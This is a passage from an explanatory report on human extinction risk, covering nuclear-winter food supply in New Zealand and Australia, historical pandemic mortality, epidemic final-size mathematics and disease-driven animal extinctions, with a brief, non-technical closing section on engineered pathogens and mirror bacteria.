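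The New Zealand Ecological Society's *The Environmental Consequences to New Zealand of Nuclear Warfare*, published in 1985, took the new research on smoke into account and reached gloomier conclusions. It relied partly on a scenario from the journal *Ambio* for a major war involving 5,742 megatons, with only 173 megatons, or 3 percent, exploding in the Southern Hemisphere. The main nuclear powers were all in the north, so attackers had few reasons to target the south, and no southern country has nuclear weapons today.

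The south would also be shielded from most fallout, which would land in the north or decay before crossing the equator. The society cited an estimate that strontium-90 in the south would rise to five times its level in 1967, after years of weapons tests. If attackers also hit every nuclear reactor, the average might reach 30 times that level, and 100 times in very rainy places. As a rough guide, 100 times the whole dose that Martin attributed to the tests in the Southern Hemisphere would be about 0.07 sieverts over 30 years, which would cause additional cancers but is far below a lethal dose.

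Soot was harder to dismiss. In the climate models of the time, most of the cooling was in the Northern Hemisphere, and the society expected the ocean to keep New Zealand above freezing, though unseasonably cool. But it warned that the smoke might reach the stratosphere and darken the Southern Hemisphere too. Heating at the southern edge of the cloud might reverse the normal circulation and drive smoke across the equator.

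Later simulations confirmed the warning about the stratosphere. In Xia's scenarios, the soot covers both hemispheres and is only slightly thinner in the south. The south's main remaining advantage is its large area of ocean, which keeps nearby land milder. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, New Zealand would cool by up to 5°C and its harvests would shrink by 8 to 61 percent, depending on the war. A fall of 3°C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury, on the South Island, by about 40 days. In Southland, at the southern end of the country, grain might not ripen at all.

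Another New Zealand investigation, the Nuclear Impacts Study of 1987, returned to the earlier concern about trade. According to Boyd and Wilson, it predicted fundamental disruption even if no bomb fell on the country and the climate didn't change. It also questioned whether the government could keep control.

### Fuel and spare parts

That worry is probably more serious now. New Zealand has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its refined fuel. Only 1.2 percent of its vehicles are electric, and almost all its food travels by road. It also imports tyres, valves, lubricating oil, fertiliser and electronics, and often flies in specialists to repair important machinery. Boyd and Wilson list all these weaknesses, even though they ranked New Zealand second only to Australia among the islands they compared on 13 measures, including energy, infrastructure and political stability.

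Boyd and Wilson were partly replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. They thought that one failure could lead to another until the country was farming at an 18th-century level. That difference matters enormously for Ord's question about civilisation but much less for extinction, since hundreds of millions of people lived by farming in the 18th century, although they had working animals, tools and skills that a modern country would have to replace.

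Food production needs relatively little fuel. New Zealand uses about 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year and keeps roughly 28 days' supply, or 284 million litres. In *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (2024), Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues calculated how much diesel it would take to grow enough of a single food for the entire population and move it to processing plants. In a normal climate, wheat would need as little as 5.4 million litres a year, potatoes 12.3 million and milk 38.7 million. The existing dairy industry could supply most of the country's calories in a nuclear winter, but it would use more fuel than growing wheat or potatoes.

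If the cold reduced wheat yields by 61 percent, farmers would have to plant more than twice as much land, and the diesel requirement would rise to about 14 million litres. The national reserve could in theory cover that for 20 years, but diesel deteriorates in storage, and hospitals, ferries and delivery trucks would also need it. Boyd and colleagues expected the reserve to last only months even under strict rationing. They proposed making biodiesel from canola, an oilseed crop, which would take between 1 and 7 percent of the country's grain land.

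The shortage is dangerous mainly if nobody reserves fuel for farms. In 2020 the government's national fuel plan listed emergency services, health care and food distribution as critical customers but apparently left out farm machinery.

### How far people could adapt

Xia's group assumed that farmers kept planting the same crops in the same fields, though farmers would have strong reasons to change. Those in warmer countries could plant cold-tolerant varieties from the north, a strategy called crop relocation. In *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) thought that Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand could do well in a nuclear winter, especially if northern countries helped them obtain such crops.

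Traditional local crop varieties, which farmers have bred over generations to suit one place, would often no longer suit it once the climate changed. *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe* (McLaughlin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined this mismatch in barley, maize, rice and sorghum. In severe cases, most countries would have no suitable varieties within their borders, and the right seed might be on another continent. PreventionWeb reports that the Penn State researchers who modelled the maize harvest want governments to prepare "agricultural resilience kits" of faster-growing, cold-adapted seed in advance.

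Other proposals don't depend on ordinary farming. Seaweed could supply a significant share of the world's calories, particularly around the Pacific. Paper mills and breweries could turn plant fibre into sugar, and factories could grow edible microbes on natural gas. Researchers call these resilient foods because people could produce them with little sunlight.

Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, modelled the 150 Tg case with and without international trade. They chose the mix of foods by linear optimisation, which finds the best result under fixed limits. They concluded that with resilient foods and continued trade, the world could potentially feed its entire population. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* found combinations of resilient foods with no life-threatening deficiencies, provided that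 people could increase production quickly enough.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) estimates that if all farming stopped, the United States could probably build enough factories to meet its nutritional needs before its food reserves ran out, even if the disaster came without warning when stocks were at their annual low. But a nuclear war would destroy American factories, so the estimate is more relevant to whether people can live without harvests than to who would survive such a war.

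All these results describe what is technically possible. Xia's group thought the changes would be difficult to make soon enough to help in the second year, when its death count stops. But new foods that arrive too late for billions of people might still reach the survivors in time to prevent extinction.

### Refugees, strikes and disorder

The optimistic studies often rely on trade, which might be one of the first things to collapse. In *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modeled the world's food trade as a network and found that a severe loss of sunlight would reduce imports by 50 to 100 percent in many countries. After the Tambora eruption, a far milder shock, Europe could avoid famine only by importing Russian grain, according to the 2026 review by Jehn and colleagues.

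Countries with food would also attract people without it. Boyd and Wilson's figures imply that Indonesia and the Philippines could not fully feed about 105 million of their people, while Australia and New Zealand together could feed an extra 89 million. The surplus would cover most of the shortage if governments agreed to send it and ships could deliver it. Otherwise, some of those people might try to reach Australia, and another country might try to invade it.

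Australia is also the most likely of the five refuges to be attacked, because it is allied with the United States and hosts the Pine Gap intelligence station. A strike on a few bases would leave most of its farmland undamaged, because ten one-megaton weapons would flatten only about 1,550 km² of the country's 7.7 million km². An explosion high above the continent could do wider damage if its electromagnetic pulse disabled the electricity supply. Boyd, replying to a reader, thought this was a reason to prepare at least two island refuges, in different hemispheres.

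Disorder is much harder to model than cold. Boyd and Wilson describe how frightened people might leave the cities and stop going to work while prices soared and the government struggled to ration food. In their review, Jehn and colleagues suggest that trust, equality and good government may affect the outcome more than the natural environment does. Much of their historical evidence comes from events far less severe than the 150 Tg case, such as the cold period of the sixth century and Covid-19.

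The food studies assume that social order holds. Xia's group assumed that governments could feed as many people as possible while the rest starved, and Boyd and Wilson divided each country's food equally among its people. The studies tested whether some societies could produce enough food, not whether they would share it or remain peaceful. Disorder could therefore kill many millions of people whom the models count as fed, but it would have to be extraordinarily destructive to kill everyone. If Australia lost nine-tenths of the food it could still grow in a severe nuclear winter to disorder, the rest could feed about 11 million people.

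## Mortality records: the Black Death, the Americas and 1918

Great pandemics have already happened, unlike a large nuclear war, so historians can study the evidence they left. Most of the discussion concerns three cases: the Black Death of the 14th century, the collapse of the indigenous population of the Americas after 1492, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920.

All of these death tolls are estimates. Few governments registered deaths before the 19th century, and even in 1918 officials in much of the world missed many deaths or recorded the wrong cause. Researchers usually compare the population before and after the disaster, or assume that other places suffered about as badly as a well-documented one. The comparison fails if nobody counted the population beforehand, and the assumption is wrong if the disease struck unevenly.

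### The Black Death

The Black Death was a pandemic of plague, a bacterial disease, that crossed Europe between 1347 and 1352. According to Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, 19th-century historians concluded from chroniclers' descriptions that it killed at least a quarter of Europeans. Later historians found administrative records that allowed proper statistics for parts of England, France, Italy and the Netherlands, and some of their studies put the losses at half the population or more. Ole Benedictow's *The Black Death 1346–1353* (2004) is a leading source for the claim that at least half of all Europeans died, which would mean about 50 million deaths.

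The well-documented places may not be typical. Many of the best records come from towns, where people lived close together in poor sanitary conditions, but at least three-quarters of the people in every European region lived in the countryside. There is no direct evidence of the plague's death toll in Bohemia or Finland, and historians have filled such gaps with figures from elsewhere.

Izdebski's group studied pollen, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on written records. Some cereal pollen settles in lakes and bogs. If half the farmers in a region die, the survivors cultivate less land, so cereal pollen becomes scarcer and shrubs and trees spread over the empty fields. The group gathered 1,634 samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries, sorted the sites into 21 regions, and compared the century before the plague with the century after it. They checked the pollen from Sweden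 and Poland against payments of Peter's pence, a tax that went to the pope. Both kinds of evidence pointed to decline in Sweden and growth in Poland.

Cereal growing fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy, which agrees with written accounts of terrible losses there. But it held steady or expanded in much of central and eastern Europe, and in parts of Ireland and Iberia.

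This is good evidence against a uniform loss of half the population, but it doesn't give a new total, because nobody can yet convert pollen into a head count. The pollen records had an average resolution of 58 years, so they could miss a sharp fall if settlers soon took over the empty farms. The group also had too few suitable sites in England and the Low Countries, where historians have studied the plague closely. Uneven losses could still change the total. If, for example, half of Europe's people lived in regions that lost 50 percent and the other half in regions that lost 10 percent, the average loss would be 30 percent.

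If 50 million deaths were half of Europe's population, a quarter would be 25 million. The world then had very roughly 400 million people, so the European deaths alone would be 6 to 12 percent of humanity. Plague also killed people in western Asia and Africa, but the toll there is even less certain. The Black Death may therefore have killed a tenth of humanity within a few years, which neither of the other two disasters did.

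### The Americas after 1492

The largest loss on any continent came after Europeans arrived in the Americas. Epidemics often spread ahead of the Europeans, so many people had already died by the time colonial officials took a census.

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) describes how historians estimate earlier populations from tribute payments, baptisms and army sizes, while archaeologists use the remains of houses, pottery and farmed soils. All these methods need assumptions, such as how many people shared a house or how many houses were occupied at once. One researcher who re-examined the tribute records for central Mexico could only narrow its population to between 2.2 and 28 million.

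Koch's group collected 119 published estimates for seven regions and added them together in every possible combination, without judging which were better. Their central estimate for the whole of the Americas in 1492 was 60.5 million people, and the middle half of the combinations lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. For 1600 they used 6 million, the median of earlier published figures. That is a decline of 54.5 million people, or 90 percent.

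The estimated range of 87 to 92 percent for the loss allows only for uncertainty about the starting population. Published estimates of the population remaining in the 17th century run from 4.5 to 14.4 million, and if the highest is right, the loss from 60.5 million was 76 percent. Some older studies treated early colonial censuses as counts of the population before contact, which makes the loss look much smaller still.

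Estimates from several regions support a population decline near 90 percent. Central Mexico's population fell about 87 percent, from perhaps 20 million in 1519 to 2.7 million at the census of 1568. The Inca heartland's fell 93 percent, from about 9 million to 670,000 by 1620. In the Jemez province, in what is now the southwestern United States, archaeologists found that the population fell 87 percent within a century of contact. But on the coast of Peru the population at first fell by only about 10 percent, which suggests that the epidemics came in local waves rather than striking the whole continent at once.

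A 90 percent fall in population over a century is also different from an epidemic that kills 90 percent of the people alive when it starts. Everyone living in 1492 would have died by 1600 in any case. The population shrank because deaths exceeded births by an average of about 2 percent of the population a year for 108 years, and part of that gap was due to fewer births.

### Eight diseases in succession

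The Black Death was a single disease, but at least eight reached the Americas: smallpox, influenza, measles, typhus, pneumonia, scarlet fever, malaria and yellow fever. According to Koch and colleagues, "virgin soil" epidemics, which are outbreaks among people with no earlier exposure to a disease, often killed about 30 percent of the population. Surviving smallpox gave no protection against measles, so the losses multiplied.

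If eight diseases each killed 30 percent of the people who remained, about 6 percent of the population (0.7⁸) would be left, ignoring births. If the population had also grown by 0.5 percent a year for a century, about 9.5 percent of the original number would be left, which is close to what Koch's group found. Even a long series of such epidemics would be a slow route to extinction, since it would take 31 of them, with no births in between, to reduce 60.5 million people to fewer than 1,000.

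Some single epidemics seem to have been much worse. Koch and colleagues list mortality estimates of 80 percent for an outbreak in Mexico between 1545 and 1548 of *cocolitzli*, a disease whose identity is still uncertain, and 87 percent for malaria in the northwestern United States in the 1830s. If smallpox killed between 30 and 50 percent of Mexico's 20 million people in 1520, and *cocolitzli* then killed 80 percent of the rest, between 2 and 2.8 million would have remained, a range that includes the census count of 2.7 million. This leaves little room for deaths from war, forced labour or other diseases. Unless births made up for those deaths, either the original population was larger or at least one of the epidemics was less deadly than the estimates suggest.

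### Separating disease from conquest

Koch and colleagues regard epidemics as the main cause of the population collapse in the Americas, but they don't calculate how many people died of each cause. Europeans also killed people in war, enslaved them and forced them to move. Crops failed when too many farmers were ill, and households that fell ill together had nobody to nurse them. Survivors also had fewer children.

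These causes are hard to separate even in principle, because their effects multiply. For illustration, if disease kills 80 percent of the people it reaches and conquest kills half, together they reduce 60.5 million people to about 6 million, whichever comes first. Disease kills 48.4 million people, about 89 percent of the dead, if it comes first, but only 24.2 million, about 44 percent, if conquest does. In reality the two overlapped for generations, so no single percentage for disease would be correct.

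There are two main explanations for why the losses continued for so long. The first is genetic. The peoples of the Americas descended from a fairly small group of migrants and were less genetically diverse than Asians, so a disease that overcame one person's defences might easily overcome another's. Koch and colleagues report that nobody has shown that this lower diversity made the epidemics deadlier. The second is that conquest and social breakdown made each disease worse. If that is right, the same diseases might have killed considerably fewer than 90 percent of people who were free, fed and cared for. But conquest can't explain all the deaths, because many people died in places no European had yet reached.

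Some peoples did disappear. By 1570 about 22,000 indigenous people remained in the Caribbean, where most estimates put the original population at 300,000 to 500,000 and some put it in the millions. Explorers on the east coast of North America in the 1530s reported dense Iroquois settlements that later vanished. Hunger and conflict with settlers, as well as disease, contributed to the end of the Beothuk of Newfoundland, whose last known member died in 1829. Sometimes a society ended while its descendants lived on among other peoples, but a small group with nowhere to go could die out completely.

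### How many people died in 1918

The 1918 influenza came in three main waves, the second by far the deadliest. Unlike most influenza, it killed large numbers of young adults. The standard estimate from the 1920s was 21.5 million deaths, while a 1991 study estimated 24.7 to 39.3 million.

*Updating the Accounts* (Johnson and Mueller 2002) adds up national estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza and reaches 48.8 million, rounded to 50 million. Johnson and Mueller thought the true toll might be as much as twice that, because officials had often overlooked rural and indigenous people or counted only the deadliest wave. The familiar figure of 100 million is therefore an allowance for unrecorded deaths, not a sum of national estimates. Some entries in the paper's tables are also doubtful. The figures for Cameroon imply that 44.5 percent of its people died, probably because the death toll covers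 a larger area than the population figure.

Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018), in *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, instead took deaths from all causes in 1918 and 1919 and subtracted the number expected from the years just before and after. This method includes influenza deaths that doctors attributed to other causes. They had suitable records for 13 countries, most of them in Europe, and for British India. They corrected for deaths in the First World War, calculated an average death rate, and applied it to the whole world. They estimated 17.4 million deaths and considered anything over 25 million unrealistic. They pointed out that a toll of 100 million would put India's death rate below the world average, although historians usually describe India as the country that suffered most.

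Our World in Data compares these totals with a world population of 1.8 billion. The lowest total is almost 1 percent of that population, 50 million is 2.7 percent and 100 million is 5.4 percent.

Much of the disagreement is about India. Johnson and Mueller put its toll at 18.5 million, more than Spreeuwenberg's group found for the whole world. Chandra and Kassens-Noor (2014), in *The evolution of pandemic influenza*, give 10 to 20 million. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues suspected that malaria and famine had inflated such figures, because India's death rate was already unusually high in the first eight months of 1918, before the deadly second wave. If that excess had lasted all year, other causes would have killed about 2.2 million extra people, a large correction that would still leave most of India's estimated toll.

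Their averaging may matter more. India had 60 percent of the people in the sample but seems to have counted as one of 14 countries, with the same weight as Iceland. If India instead lost 4.39 percent of its people, the excess death rate in *Influenza activity in Saint Joseph, Missouri 1910-1923*, about 13 million people died there. The world total is then about 21 million if everywhere else had the death rate Johnson and Mueller give for Europe, or about 41 million if it had their rate for Africa. These rough sums suggest that 17.4 million is too low and that 100 million is much too high.

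Even official death registers can't be assumed to be reliable. Estimates from Japan's death records for the 1918–19 influenza pandemic range from 257,000 to 481,000 deaths. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) used population counts from each prefecture and found a population loss of about 2 million, or 3.7 percent. Some of that loss may be births that never happened, but the gap is very wide for a country with a working registration system.

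For extinction, the dispute hardly matters. At least 94 percent of humanity survived on any of these estimates.

### Samoa, Labrador and quarantine

Influenza death rates in 1918 varied greatly between and within countries. Denmark lost about 0.2 percent of its people, while one group of Indian provinces lost 7.8 percent. In New Zealand, influenza killed 4.2 percent of Māori, seven times the rate of 0.6 percent among people of European descent.

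Some of the worst losses were on Pacific islands. Johnson and Mueller report that influenza killed 5.5 percent of the population in Fiji, 16 percent in Nauru and 8,500 people in New Zealand-controlled Western Samoa, where a ship from Auckland had brought the disease in November 1918. The Samoan deaths equal 23.6 percent of the 1921 population of 36,000, but that figure postdates the epidemic, so the published rate of 22 percent is probably more accurate.

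Historians often contrast Western Samoa with neighbouring American Samoa, where the American naval governor closed the ports to keep the disease out. Johnson and Mueller's table of deaths has no entry for American Samoa, which is weaker evidence of no deaths than a recorded zero would be. Australia is better documented. Its maritime quarantine kept the epidemic out until early 1919, and the country lost less than 0.3 percent of its people.

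Isolation could save an entire community from influenza, but only until the disease arrived. In Okak and Hebron, two small Inuit settlements on the coast of Labrador, influenza killed most of the inhabitants after the yearly supply ship called in 1918, and the survivors abandoned Okak. Remote communities often had little earlier exposure to influenza, and if nearly everyone fell ill at once, nobody could fetch food or keep the fires going.

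### The losses compared

The table uses a world population of roughly 400 million before the Black Death, 450 million in 1500 and 1.8 billion in 1918. The first two figures are uncertain.

| Region | Period | Share of the region's people lost | Share of the world's people lost | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1347–1352 | 25% to over 50%, very uneven | 6–12%, counting only Europe | Good for some districts, absent for many regions |
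| The Americas | 1492–1600 | About 90%, from all causes | About 12%, over a century | Weak: nobody counted the population in 1492 |
| Central Mexico | 1519–1568 | About 87%, from all causes | About 4% | A census at the end, indirect estimates for the start |
| World | 1918–1920 | 1–5% | 1–5% | Good for much of Europe, poor for most of Asia and Africa |
| India | 1918–1919 | 3–7% | 0.6–1.1% | Flawed death records, partly checked against population counts |
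| Western Samoa | 1918 | About 22% | Under 0.001% | Fairly good, but the population figure is from 1921 |

The Americas suffered the worst losses of any large region, near 90 percent, from several diseases and a conquest over about a century. The worst losses for the world as a whole were around 10 percent. Even if the whole world had lost the same share as the Americas, about 45 million of the 450 million people alive in 1500 would have survived, more than enough to continue the species if they could feed themselves.

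Regional and global losses differed because a disease that devastated one region often did far less damage in another, where it never arrived or people had already been exposed to it. The diseases that killed so many people in the Americas were already common in Europe and Asia, where most adults had survived them in childhood.

### Rarer diseases and a more connected world

Less than 700 years have passed since the Black Death. If a far worse pandemic occurred on average once every 100,000 years, the chance of seeing one in that time would be under 1 percent. Over the roughly 5,000 years of written records, the chance would still be only about 5 percent. Historical death tolls are therefore good evidence about pandemics that happen every few centuries, but they can't rule out much rarer ones.

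Some changes since these pandemics have also reduced the danger, while others have increased it. Doctors can now cure plague with antibiotics, and vaccination has eliminated smallpox, so the same diseases would kill far fewer people today. Travel is much faster, but Spreeuwenberg and colleagues found that the 1918 influenza pandemic, which spread by ship and train, went round the world at a similar speed to the 2009 one, although the later pandemic reached the Southern Hemisphere sooner. An island might now have days to decide whether to close its borders, while Australia had months in 1918. If it did close them, it would have to manage without imports that few islands needed then.

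Contact between continents has given most people some exposure to the same common diseases, so no large population is as vulnerable to them as the peoples of the Americas were in 1492. But no population anywhere would have had prior exposure to a completely new disease.

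## Whether a disease can drive a species extinct

The number of people a completely new disease could kill depends on how many it infects and on the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. The number infected depends mainly on the basic reproduction number, or R0, the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity.

### The final size of an epidemic

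Epidemics usually end before everyone has caught the disease, because each new case meets fewer and fewer people who can still catch it. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, calculate the eventual total with a model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. If *z* is the share of the population that the disease infects before it dies out, then

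*z* = 1 − exp(−R0 × *z*)

If an epidemic infects a share *z* of the population, each person has an average of R0 × *z* infectious contacts. The chance of having none is exp(−R0 × *z*), which must equal the share of people who escape infection, 1 − *z*.

When R0 is 3, the solution is about 0.94, so the disease infects 94 percent of people. If 90 percent of infections were fatal, it would kill 0.94 × 0.9, or 85 percent of the population. Of today's 8.2 billion people, about 490 million would never catch it and 770 million would catch it and recover. When R0 is 10, the disease would infect all but about 0.005 percent of people, and with the same fatality rate, a tenth of humanity would still survive.

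The survivors are the people the disease never infects and the people who recover from it. If *z* is the share of the population infected and *f* is the infection fatality rate, survivors make up (1 − *z*) + *z*(1 − *f*) of the population.

| R0 | Share infected | Survivors if 90% of infections are fatal | Survivors if 99% are fatal | Survivors if all are fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 2.3 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion |
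| 3 | 94% | 1.3 billion | 570 million | 490 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 870 million | 140 million | 57 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 820 million | 82 million | 370,000 |

Beyond a certain point, making a disease more contagious adds few deaths unless it is almost always fatal. At a fatality rate of 90 percent, doubling R0 from 5 to 10 lowers the number of survivors only from 870 million to 820 million. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, but it hardly ever spreads from one person to another.

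The number of people who would escape infection is much less certain, because the equation assumes a closed population in which everyone mixes evenly and is equally likely to catch the disease. Ferrari, Perkins and colleagues (2011), in *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling*, simulated epidemics among people with unequal numbers of contacts. The disease reached the best-connected people first and then spread less easily among the rest, so the equation probably overstates how many people a real epidemic would infect. But the fatality rate could rise during a severe epidemic if nobody was well enough to fetch food or nurse the sick, as happened in Labrador in 1918.

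### Falling population density

Biologists have proposed several reasons why natural diseases rarely drive the species they infect extinct. The best known is that the disease eventually has too few animals left to infect. If each infected animal meets fewer others as the population thins, a disease with an R0 of 10 at full density has an R0 of only 1 once nine-tenths of the animals are gone, and it then dies out.

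De Castro and Bolker (2005), in *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction*, reviewed the theory and compared it with evidence from wild populations. In the simplest models, a parasite that infects only one species, and spreads less as that species becomes rarer, always goes extinct before its host. In field studies, the most common explanations for exceptions were a small host population or a reservoir, meaning another species that carries the disease without suffering much from it. A reservoir can keep infecting the more vulnerable species until none are left. In a small population, an epidemic can leave so few survivors that chance events eliminate the species. For example, if an epidemic kills 90 percent of 50 animals, the five survivors might all be male.

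The limit also fails if the rate of contact doesn't fall with density. Animals may still find mates when few animals are left, so a sexually transmitted disease can keep spreading in a sparse population. Mosquitoes can likewise seek out the remaining hosts. Ferrari and colleagues explain that under these conditions, a lethal disease with an R0 above 2 could in theory kill off its host.

Ferrari and colleagues report that measles has a similar R0 in large and small populations, although researchers have usually assumed that diseases like it spread more easily in larger ones. Surveys of hepatitis B, in populations ranging from a village of a few hundred people to more than 10 million, also found no sign that people in larger populations caught it younger. This is probably because most people regularly meet a limited number of others, however big their city is. After a catastrophe, survivors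 who still gathered in groups of the same size might therefore infect one another about as easily as before, even if most of the surrounding country was empty.

Falling density therefore protects humans less than the simplest models suggest. Even so, direct evidence of a disease causing extinction is rare. According to Ferrari and colleagues, de Castro and Bolker found it in only one of 43 field papers. A disease that spread regardless of density would also leave alive anyone who recovered.

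### Killing, spreading and resistance

Another proposed limit is the trade-off between killing and spreading. Suppose each infected person infects one other person a day. R0 is 10 if they remain infectious for ten days, but only 2 if the disease kills them after two days. Strains that kill quickly therefore tend to lose out to strains that leave their hosts alive and infectious longer.

But the trade-off applies only when deaths reduce a disease's spread. HIV kills most infected people who go untreated, but usually years after infection, so they have plenty of time to pass it on. A reservoir also weakens the trade-off, because the disease can persist in one species while killing another. Milder strains also take time to evolve, so a fast pandemic could infect most of humanity before one became common.

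The Tasmanian devil, a carnivorous marsupial, is a severe test of these arguments. Since 1996 a contagious facial cancer, spread by biting, has reached most of the devils' range. It kills nearly every animal that catches it and has reduced local populations by an average of 77 percent. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, an early paper on the outbreak, warned that extinction was possible because devils bite each other particularly during mating, so the cancer might keep spreading even at low population density. It also said that its authors knew of no disease confined to one species that had driven that species extinct.

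Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *The devil in more detail*, now think the cancer is unlikely to wipe out the devils. Infected females often live long enough to breed again, and sick animals have less contact with others. Devils have also evolved rapidly in response to the disease, and in some of them tumours have shrunk without treatment. For two lineages of the cancer, the average number of new infections per case rose to about 3.5 and then fell to about 1. In one model, the cancer disappeared within 100 years in 57 percent of simulations, the devils disappeared in 21 percent, and both survived in the rest. The devils were more likely to survive in a later model that let both evolve.

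Inherited resistance is probably a more useful defence for devils than for people. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* used a model to compare infectious disease with a constant environmental stress that affects every individual. Populations were more likely to adapt in time to a disease, partly because some individuals escaped infection and kept breeding. Devils have a new generation about every two years, so they have had roughly 15 since 1996, while 15 human generations would take about 400 years. People couldn't evolve resistance during a pandemic that lasted a year or two, so some would need to have it already. If one person in 10,000 did, 820,000 people would survive for that reason alone, but it is possible that nobody would be resistant to a new disease.

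### Animals lost to disease

*Evidence for the role of infectious disease in species extinction and endangerment* (Smith et al., 2006) reports that disease contributed to 31 of 833 known plant and animal extinctions since 1500 (3.7 percent) and to the decline of fewer than 8 percent of 2,852 critically endangered species. In many of these cases disease was one of several causes, and much of the evidence was anecdotal.

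The true share may be higher. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024) point out in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* that disease is easy to miss and very hard to prove once a species is extinct. One of the few certain cases is *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian snail whose last known members died of a parasitic infection at London Zoo. Other causes had already eliminated it in the wild.

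Chytridiomycosis, a fungal infection of amphibians' skin, is the most destructive known wildlife disease. The amphibian trade carried the fungus from Asia around the world, and many species had no evolved defences against it. McCallum and colleagues cite a count of more than 70 species driven extinct and about 500 endangered. The usual limits on disease don't stop the fungus from infecting vulnerable frogs as they die out, because it spreads through water and persists in tadpoles and hardier species.

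Other biologists have disputed the data behind this count, and the evidence for individual species is often weak. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* looked at 421 species that the fungus was supposed to threaten. Researchers had confirmed both that the fungus was present and that it made the animals ill in only 15 percent of them, or about 63 species. The fungus may still threaten many of the others, though no one has proved it. The exact number of extinctions is uncertain, but the disease has probably wiped out dozens of species, which is enough to refute the idea that diseases never destroy their hosts.

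The best-studied case among mammals is the loss of two rat species found only on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean. *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island* (Wyatt, Campos and colleagues, 2008) describes how visitors found the native rats abundant in 1887. A ship probably brought black rats to the island in 1899. Soon afterwards people saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths, and by 1908 both native species had apparently disappeared. A parasitologist of the time suspected a trypanosome, a single-celled blood parasite that fleas on the black rats may have carried.

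A century later, Wyatt and colleagues tested 21 museum specimens and found trypanosome DNA in six, but in none of the three native rats collected before black rats arrived. The timing fits the idea that black rats brought the parasite, but the sample is tiny. Only two of the six positive specimens were native rats, and repeat tests confirmed just one of those. The three earlier specimens also belonged to the other native species, so they can't show whether the infected species already carried the parasite before black rats arrived.

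Black rats might instead have eaten the native rats or competed with them for food. Wyatt and colleagues thought this less likely, because black rats live alongside another rat species on eight of the Marshall Islands, and because Christmas Island's native shrew survived until at least 1985. Their explanation is plausible, but *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* cautions that a proposed cause of extinction is more credible if it has affected many species over time than if it explains only one case.

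Hawaii shows a stronger pattern, across several species. At least 12 kinds of land bird vanished there around the end of the 19th century, when avian malaria was first becoming apparent. Several of the surviving species live only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for malaria to spread. McCallum and colleagues think islands suffer so many of these losses because their populations are small, newcomers easily bring in diseases and reservoir species, and isolated animals have had no chance to evolve defences. In 1918, isolation likewise protected remote human communities only until influenza arrived.

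### How far people resemble these animals

People share some of these weaknesses. No one would have immunity to a new disease, and animals could act as a reservoir, as wild birds do for influenza and rodents do for plague.

In other ways, humans are very different from the lost species. Christmas Island covers 135 km², while people live on every continent and on thousands of islands, in climates from deserts to the Arctic. A disease that depended on warm weather or a particular mosquito couldn't reach them all. People can also work out how a disease spreads and change their behaviour. If R0 is 3, cutting infectious contacts by more than two-thirds stops the epidemic from growing, though people would still have to produce and deliver food.

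A large range doesn't always protect a species from disease. A single die-off has killed up to 60 percent of all saiga antelopes, which live on the plains of Central Asia. According to McCallum and colleagues, the cause was a bacterium that most of the animals already carried harmlessly, until unusual heat and humidity made it deadly. Nothing similar has happened to humans, but the case shows that an epidemic doesn't always have to spread from place to place.

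Disease can also kill a species indirectly. The eelgrass limpet, a sea snail, died out after a disease destroyed eelgrass beds on the American coast, according to *One Health, emerging infectious diseases and wildlife*. The human equivalent would be a crop disease, but people eat many kinds of plants and animals, so one such disease would be far more likely to cause a famine than extinction.

The evidence suggests that a natural pandemic is very unlikely to cause human extinction on its own. It would have to reach almost every community and kill almost everyone it infected, and no known human disease has come close to doing both.

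### Engineered pathogens

Much of that reassurance comes from evolution. A natural disease persists only if it keeps spreading, so a strain that kills its hosts too quickly tends to die out. The designer of a biological weapon might not care whether the pathogen lasted, and could try to combine traits that rarely occur together in nature. The trade-off between killing and spreading would then no longer be a reason to expect a low death rate. People might also lack inherited resistance, and a deliberate release could give remote communities less time to isolate themselves.

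Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who study catastrophic biological risks, argued in 2017 that advances in biotechnology could lead to agents more dangerous than any in nature. They still considered human extinction from such an agent extremely unlikely, though they couldn't rule it out. Toby Ord also considers engineered pandemics a much greater threat than natural ones.

The ecological limits are less reliable for engineered pathogens, but some would still apply. Such a pathogen would still have to reach people in isolated places, and anyone who recovered would add to the number of survivors. It would also mutate as it spread, and natural selection would favour the versions that spread best, whatever its designers had intended.

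Mirror bacteria could escape some of the limits that usually stop a disease from driving a species extinct. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same forms to build its proteins and DNA, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise these bacteria, and that the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them.

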